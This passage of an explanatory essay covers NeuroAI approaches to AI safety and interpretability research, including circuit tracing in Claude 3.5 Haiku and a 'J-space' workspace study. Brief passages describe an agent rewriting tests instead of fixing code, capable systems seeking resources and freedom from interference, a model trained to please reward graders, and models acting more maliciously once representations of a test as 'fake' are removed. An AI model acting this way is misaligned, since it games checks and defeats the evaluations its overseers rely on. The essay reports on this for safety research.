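Patrick Mineault, the neuroscientist who debated Brunton about predictive models, and his colleagues take a broader view in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They are interested in people as the only known agents with general intelligence, who also cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore without too much danger, understand what a speaker means and cooperate. They evaluate several ways to give AI these strengths. Three of them depend directly on brain models or recordings:

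- copying the brain's representations, its ways of processing information, or its architecture;
- building robust vision and movement by imitating brain data and bodies;
- fine-tuning AI systems on brain data, which means giving an already trained system further training with recordings.

In a simple form of fine-tuning, a language model would have to predict a person's brain activity as well as the next piece of text:

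total error = error on text + w × error on brain recordings

The weight w sets how much the recordings count. If two versions of the model were equally good with text, this training would favour the one whose internal activity better predicted brain activity. The hope is that the recordings contain information people don't write down about how they understand and judge things.

Since the roadmap, results from the mouse twins and the controller with a fly's wiring suggest that AI can benefit from brain data, but neither project concerned safety. Centaur is closer to the human case, although it learned from people's choices rather than their brain data. It often kept predicting typical human choices after researchers changed the instructions. A model can therefore become more human-like on average without becoming safer, because it may still ignore what someone has just asked it to do.

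Brain recordings also capture motives we don't want an AI to copy, such as enjoyment of revenge, along with those we do, such as the desire to comfort a child. Researchers would therefore have to choose which people, situations and reactions the AI should imitate. Current human scans also average over so many neurons that they may miss the relevant signals. Byrnes faces the same choice about motives, but in his scheme the designer can at least see which rewards are in the list.

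Emulating a whole person would avoid the need to identify the mechanisms. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely leave out neuromodulators such as dopamine, so an emulation could have a person's wiring but lack much of what motivates them. Byrnes says it would be hard to get an emulation running without dangerous changes to its personality. Even a perfect emulation would face temptations that the original person never did.

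### Speeding up the danger, and arriving too late

Research on how people come to care could also help someone build a dangerous AI. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, whoever works out its learning algorithm will have most of what they need to build AGI, whether or not they know how to make it kind. He reports that most groups working towards brain-like AI are committed to publishing their ideas and code, so such a discovery would probably spread quickly.

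His division of the brain suggests a partial answer, which is to study the steering system first. Knowing how the hypothalamus produces sympathy would not explain how the cortex learns physics, whereas a whole-brain connectome maps both. But *Steering subsystems* argues that knowledge of steering can also be dangerous, because adding such a system to a language model could turn a passive predictor into an agent with goals and make it much more capable. The article also describes a benefit, which is that aligning the steering part should be somewhat simpler than aligning everything it steers.

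The opposite worry is that the maps will come too late to matter. An essayist for Asimov Press took up brain emulation mainly in the hope that it would reduce the risks from advanced AI, but is now less certain because AI has moved so fast. The essayist expects the first human brain emulation within a few decades, and even a complete map of a mouse brain is years away. Byrnes would like brain scanning to come before brain-like AGI. If it doesn't, he considers asking an AGI to invent the technology within a couple of years, perhaps using injectable nanobots, but calls that a long shot.

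But a theory of sympathy may not need a map of the whole brain. Byrnes thinks the important circuits are in the smaller part of the brain, and that researchers could begin with the hypothalamus of a mouse. Studying it might reveal how an animal recognises and responds to another's distress, but would probably reveal less about guilt or fairness. Byrnes would also like a detailed model of human emotions. He thinks a complete human connectome might provide one, after a great deal of work to interpret it, but he doesn't know how to get such a model soon. In the meantime, he plans to study why people's personalities differ, hoping to learn how differences in innate drives lead some people to value honesty and others to value being liked.

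### Tooby's warning about machines with motives

John Tooby thought it was a mistake to give machines motives of their own. In his 2015 essay on the iron law of intelligence, he wrote that animals are motivated and able to act, whereas the AI systems of the time had at most trivial motives, unconnected to a full picture of the world, and could take only a few kinds of action, such as turning a furnace on and off. He compared these systems to Buddhas, who contemplate without desire or suffering. He thought it would be "insane" to turn them into creatures "seething with desire, and able to act", because people already make more conflicting demands on one another than they can cope with.

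He also argued that evolution equipped us to worry about dominant primates, which is why we imagine machines seeking power. In his view, the foreseeable danger was people who would use computers to win their conflicts once their own drive for dominance had been triggered.

The AI agents of 2026 no longer fit Tooby's description. Such an agent is usually a language model connected to a web browser, programming tools and other software. It can work on a task for hours, choosing each step based on the results of the last. It has a broad but imperfect picture of the world, and it can take any action that software can. It is less clear whether it has motives in Tooby's sense. It pursues goals that come from its training and instructions, but it doesn't get hungry, raise children or inherit a place in a hierarchy.

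Tooby was right that such a system need not have a primate's desire to dominate, but it can do harm without one. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them. Byrnes worries about this even in a system whose only goal is human happiness. An agent whose only goal is to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. By building agents that pursue goals, developers have already given up much of the safety of a machine that only thinks, even without copying any human motive. The remaining choice is largely which goals an agent should have and what should restrain it. Tooby's concern about people still applies, because an obedient agent would also obey someone who wants to dominate others.

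Tooby's mention of suffering raises the question of whether a machine with copied motives would have interests of its own. One of Byrnes's options is to give an AI human-like emotions so that it can recognise them in others. Nobody knows whether a copied pain circuit would hurt, and calling a number in a program "displeasure" does not make it felt. If it did hurt, its designers could wrong the machine, for example by running thousands of copies in distress to see how they behaved. An AI with a copied need for attachment might also suffer if its makers isolated it or switched off its companions. Byrnes currently leans towards a different option, in which the AI learns about emotions by watching people, and researchers then find and label the concepts it has formed. That might avoid the problem, but he isn't sure whether his preferred route to honesty would work in a machine that feels nothing.

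## What brain research and AI interpretability teach each other

Byrnes's idea of finding and labelling an AI's concepts of emotion requires looking inside a trained network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal computations, and they have borrowed several methods from neuroscience. Because they can read every connection and repeat any experiment exactly, their results also give some idea of how much a complete map of a brain would explain.

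### How researchers find an artificial circuit

Interpreting a language model one unit at a time usually fails, because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. This probably happens because the model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they get round this problem at Anthropic. They start by running a language model on a large amount of text and recording the activity in each layer. They then train another network to reproduce most of what the layers calculate, using components called features. The training minimises

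total error = error in reproducing the layers + λ × penalty for active features.

The penalty, weighted by λ, forces the new network to represent each moment with few active features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as a place or a kind of word. The largest network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a time.

The next step is to trace which features drive which. For a particular prompt, the calculation is simple:

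contribution = activity of the source feature × weight of its connection to the target.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a feature that makes the model say "Austin", so it contributes 1.2. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 1.2 and the remaining features contribute −0.4, the total is 2. Without "Texas", the total would be 0.8, so if the "Austin" feature needs at least 1 to become active, suppressing "Texas" should switch it off. A full graph of such contributions can have millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential ones and group features with similar roles.

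The graph describes the substitute network, which might not work the same way as the original model. The last step is therefore to change a feature in the original and check whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin", but Dallas also connected directly to Austin.

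When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it gave words that weren't capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. That would be very hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

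The tests of how features affect each other are weaker. The researchers usually tried their changes over several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect, and their procedure guarantees some of the effects that the graph predicts. For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's answers.

A neuroscientist would recognise much of this work. Finding the texts that activate a feature resembles measuring a neuron's tuning, as Barlow did in the frog's retina. Ameisen and colleagues took the word "feature" partly from neuroscientists' "feature detectors". Suppressing a feature is like making a lesion, and switching on the California features is like stimulating a chosen group of cells. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had already used the idea of describing activity with a few active components in 1996, to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond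 to edges. Unlike neuroscientists, however, interpretability researchers can undo an intervention and run the same model again from exactly the same state.

### A network with nothing hidden

Maps of artificial networks are still very incomplete, even though these networks should be the easiest to map. Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. According to Anthropic, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words.

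In a smaller language model, the substitute network chose the same next word as the original in about half of the tests. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the two agree exactly, but the corrections are unexplained. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software, almost everything in the graph at those letters was a correction, so they could not trace how the model had come to refuse.

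The method also doesn't explain how a model selects which earlier words to use. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

These figures date from March 2025, and better tools may already explain more. But some of the difficulties would remain even with a perfect recording, because they concern how to describe what researchers see. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger substitute networks had more specialised features. Interpretability researchers therefore lack an agreed unit to count, just as psychologists do.

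Ameisen and colleagues also made a finding relevant to connectome research. They examined the connections between features without a particular prompt, which gave them a kind of connectome for the substitute network. Many of the strongest connections made no sense, because they linked features that are never active together and so never affect anything. Suppose feature A connects to feature C with a weight of 5, but A is always inactive when C is active. Feature B connects to C with a weight of only 0.5, but its activity averages 4 when C is active. A contributes nothing, while B contributes 2. When the researchers weighted each connection by the first feature's average activity while the second was active, many more of the strongest connections became interpretable.

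The correction also removes some real influences from the map, because a feature that keeps another one switched off is seldom active at the same time as it. Strong but useless connections may be rarer in a brain, where synapses take up space and use energy, but a wiring diagram alone can't show how rare they are. This limitation supports Zanichelli and colleagues' plan to record activity and map wiring in the same animals.

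### Several explanations for one network

Researchers could not infer the settings of the lobster's stomach circuit from its rhythm. In an artificial network they know all the settings, but more than one explanation can still fit. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied small networks that computed simple logical functions, which allowed them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

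One kind of ambiguity arises if a network contains two copies of the same mechanism. Either copy reproduces the behaviour without the other, so both qualify as the circuit. The other kind arises because a unit's value is a number, and the researcher has to decide which numbers count as "on". For example, if a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the researcher has to decide which of the possible sums, 0, 1 and 2, count as "on".

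| Inputs that are on | Unit's value | If "on" means above 0.5 | If "on" means above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Off | Off |
| One | 1 | On | Off |
| Both | 2 | On | On |

The unit detects that at least one input is on if the researcher uses the lower cut-off, and that both are on if the researcher uses the higher one. Even a researcher who knows everything about the unit can therefore describe it in two ways. Looking at how later units use its value may show which description fits better, but a later unit might respond both to whether any input is on and to whether both are.

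Méloux and colleagues found the same problem with the opposite approach, which starts with a candidate procedure and looks for the part of the network that carries it out. More than one procedure fitted the network, and a single procedure could fit more than one part of it.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful, as long as it lets people predict and change what the network does. Méloux and colleagues consider this view themselves. Such an explanation may be enough for correcting a wrong answer, but less so for preventing a dangerous behaviour, which might continue through a circuit nobody had found. Another reply is that an explanation should do more than match the data. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes judging mechanistic explanations by explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, which philosophers use to choose between theories that fit the same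 facts.

Sometimes the correct explanation includes several circuits. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both a two-step route to "Austin" and a shortcut, so a researcher who insisted on a single circuit would have described the model wrongly. The ambiguity over "on" and "off" is different, because it comes from the researcher's choice of description. The tests also used tiny networks. Larger networks have to do many things with the same parts, which might rule out some explanations, but they also have room for many more backup circuits.

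### The cost of searching

Even if a network has one best circuit, finding it may take too long. If a circuit can be any selection of a network's parts, a network with 30 parts has 2³⁰ possible circuits, about a billion. A network with 300 parts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Claude 3.5 Haiku's substitute network had 30 million features.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a method could find circuits without checking every possible circuit. It covers many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that is enough to produce a behaviour, and proves that many of them are intractable. If a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept is true, no method can solve every case of these problems without the running time growing impractically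 fast as networks get larger. Many versions remain intractable even when an approximately correct answer would be enough.

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) had already applied this kind of argument to minds in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*. They argued that understanding cognition by working upwards from its circuits would remain computationally hard even without the usual practical obstacles, and that accepting approximate answers would not make it tractable. If so, neuroscientists with a perfect connectome and perfect recordings would still face a search that no computer could finish in a reasonable time.

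However, the proofs are about the worst case. A method can fail on some networks and still work well on the ones people care about, just as delivery companies plan good routes although finding the best route is intractable in general. Adolfi and colleagues also showed that some less ambitious questions are tractable. For example, a researcher could remove parts one at a time until the behaviour fails, then put the last part back. With 300 parts, this takes at most 300 tests and leaves a working circuit with at least one part it can't do without, though probably not the smallest one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated searches whose results come with mathematical guarantees.

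The hardness results therefore make it unwise to assume that enough data and computing power will automatically reveal the mechanism of a brain or a language model, but they don't rule out understanding either one. To search efficiently, researchers need some idea of what they are looking for, and a map of human cognition might supply it.

### What a map of the mind could add

Lindsey and colleagues prefer to start with as few assumptions as possible because they think the hardest step is guessing the right hypothesis. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line ending in "grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. They expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the second line, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before that line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in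 about half of the poems they examined.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also did arithmetic in an unexpected way. To add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out the final digit, then combined them to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98. Someone testing the hypothesis that the model added the way schools teach would have looked for a carried digit.

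A map of human cognition would suggest some wrong hypotheses, but it could still save work, because researchers who know what to look for can often use simpler tools. It should be most useful where a language model has to predict people. If Cosmides and Tooby are right about the welfare trade-off ratio, a model that predicts stories and conversations might benefit from tracking how much weight each character gives to the others' welfare.

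Researchers could look for a representation that rises and falls with this weight and then change it. If they increased the weight that one character gives to another, the model should predict that the first will help the second more, and that the second will be less angry at the first after the same harm. If changing a single representation had both effects, the result would closely match the theory. It would not show that the model cares about anyone, since a novelist can keep track of a character's selfishness without sharing it.

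A map could also provide a standard for comparing representations. Neurons and artificial units don't correspond one to one, so neuroscientists often compare patterns of similarity, a method called representational similarity analysis. They measure how differently a brain responds to each pair of stimuli and check whether the model's differences follow the same pattern. In this invented example, larger numbers mean more different responses.

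| Pair | Brain | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 1 | 10 |
| Dog and lorry | 4 | 40 |
| Cat and lorry | 5 | 50 |

The two columns have a correlation of 1, even if no unit in the model resembles any neuron. But dogs look more like cats than like lorries, so many systems that process pictures would produce this pattern, whatever they did with the information afterwards. A map of circuit logic would allow a stricter comparison because it specifies what each representation controls. Researchers could then test whether the same change has the same effects in the brain and the model.

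### A workspace inside Claude

The most ambitious comparison of this kind so far concerns global workspace theory, an influential account of conscious thought. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that many other processes can read.

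In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported that Anthropic's Claude models contain something similar. They started with a way of finding internal states that could lead the model to say a particular word. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the internal state affects the model's final state, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. Leaving out a scaling step, they then calculated

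word scores = W × J × h.

Here h is the internal state, J is its average effect on the final state, and W is the model's own table for converting a final state into a score for each word. Averaging picks out states that tend to lead to a word in general, not only in one text. Researchers can list the highest-scoring words. The "J-space" consists of states that combine a small number of these word patterns, typically no more than 25.

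In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was near the top of the list. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, it answered "rugby".

They then tested whether the J-space has a special role in such answers or whether any representation of a concept would work. They split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and a part outside. They then swapped one concept for another using each part separately, scaled to the same strength. The new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space later, the effect of the outside part disappeared.

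This is a strong result, but the researchers had defined the space by its effect on words, so a link with speech is partly built in, as they acknowledge. The more surprising evidence comes from what the model doesn't output. They told it to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2. As it copied the sentence, "nine" appeared in the list at an intermediate layer and "seven" at a later one. In another test, the model correctly added "unacceptable" to a passage that called for an adjective next, but "adjective" appeared in the list only when the researchers asked for the part of speech. People also follow grammatical rules without thinking about them until someone asks.

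Anthropic also reports that when the J-space was blocked, Claude still conversed normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". The model could use the same J-space pattern for several tasks, such as recalling France's capital, currency or continent once "France" was active.

### Shared mechanism or loose resemblance?

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has many of the workspace's functions but only some of its structure. In the theory, separate processors compete for access to the workspace, which sends information back to them through loops. A language model has no obviously separate processors for different inputs, and the sharing the researchers found happens in one pass through the layers. The model also reads its own earlier words as it writes, which creates a kind of slow loop through the text.

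Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, questioned Anthropic's researchers during the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they recount that the report was changing at the time, partly in response to their queries. The next step in the comparison is to look for details that a loose resemblance would be unlikely to reproduce.

One such detail is ignition. In the brain, a faint stimulus tends either to trigger sudden, widespread activity or to fade away. Researchers could gradually strengthen a concept in Claude and see whether its influence grows smoothly or jumps. They would have to check this inside the network, because Claude's choice of a single word can change suddenly even when the internal change is gradual. Gurnee and colleagues saw some competition for access to the J-space, but aren't sure that it resembles ignition.

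The capacity limit is also worth testing. People can hold only a few things in mind, so a new one tends to push out an old one. The limit of 25 patterns comes partly from how the researchers defined the J-space. If adding a concept reliably weakened the others, and the model's reasoning about them got worse at the same time, that would be better evidence of a real bottleneck.

The researchers could also run a control, similar to a null wiring, by applying the same method to a network that can't reason in several steps or to one early in training. If the J-space looked much the same there, the resemblance would come more from the method than from anything the network does. Readings from open models are already available online, so other groups can look for the structure in systems that Anthropic didn't train.

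Even a successful series of tests would not show why the two systems are alike. Perhaps any system that has to use the same information in many ways benefits from a common format, and brains and language models arrived at one separately. Or the model may have learned the pattern from text written by people with workspaces. Either way, the two could share a circuit logic without having similar neural circuits. The present evidence supports a similarity in what the J-space does, but does not settle how it works. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether this involves subjective experience.

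### Reading human motives into machine parts

The method lists a word in the J-space because the model's internal state tends to make the model produce it, so the list isn't necessarily a record of what the model thinks or feels. In safety tests, the researchers saw words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" that were missing from the model's answers. When a model failed to suppress a thought as instructed, "damn" appeared. A state labelled "panic" might represent someone else's panic, or a kind of story in which people panic.

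Mistakes in interpreting features are common even when a feature has nothing to do with emotions. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the texts that activated one feature and thought it represented any sum ending in 5. It actually responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the error because they could test the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Features for panic or sympathy can't be tested this way, because nobody can write out every situation that involves those emotions.

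Removing a pattern from a model gives better evidence of what the pattern does than labelling it. During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, and removing those patterns sometimes led the model to behave maliciously when it otherwise would not have. The patterns therefore affected its behaviour, and a safety test that ignored them could give a falsely reassuring result. It is less clear that the model had been hiding its intentions, as a person might, because it may simply continue a scene differently when it represents the scene as fiction.

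In another case, a human motive explains only part of a model's mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that its developers had deliberately trained to please the automatic graders used in training, whose supposed preferences included chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Features representing the graders' preferences were active but had only a weak influence on the answer. Features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, pushed more strongly towards chocolate, apparently because training had built in a habit. Yet suppressing the features for the graders' preferences changed the answer to "vegetables", which suggests that trying to please the graders was still part of the explanation.

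Researchers who hope to find sympathy in an AI system would need to check that a candidate feature responds to distress in situations unlike the ones they used to label it. They would also need to check that strengthening the feature makes the system give up something to help, not just write kinder sentences.
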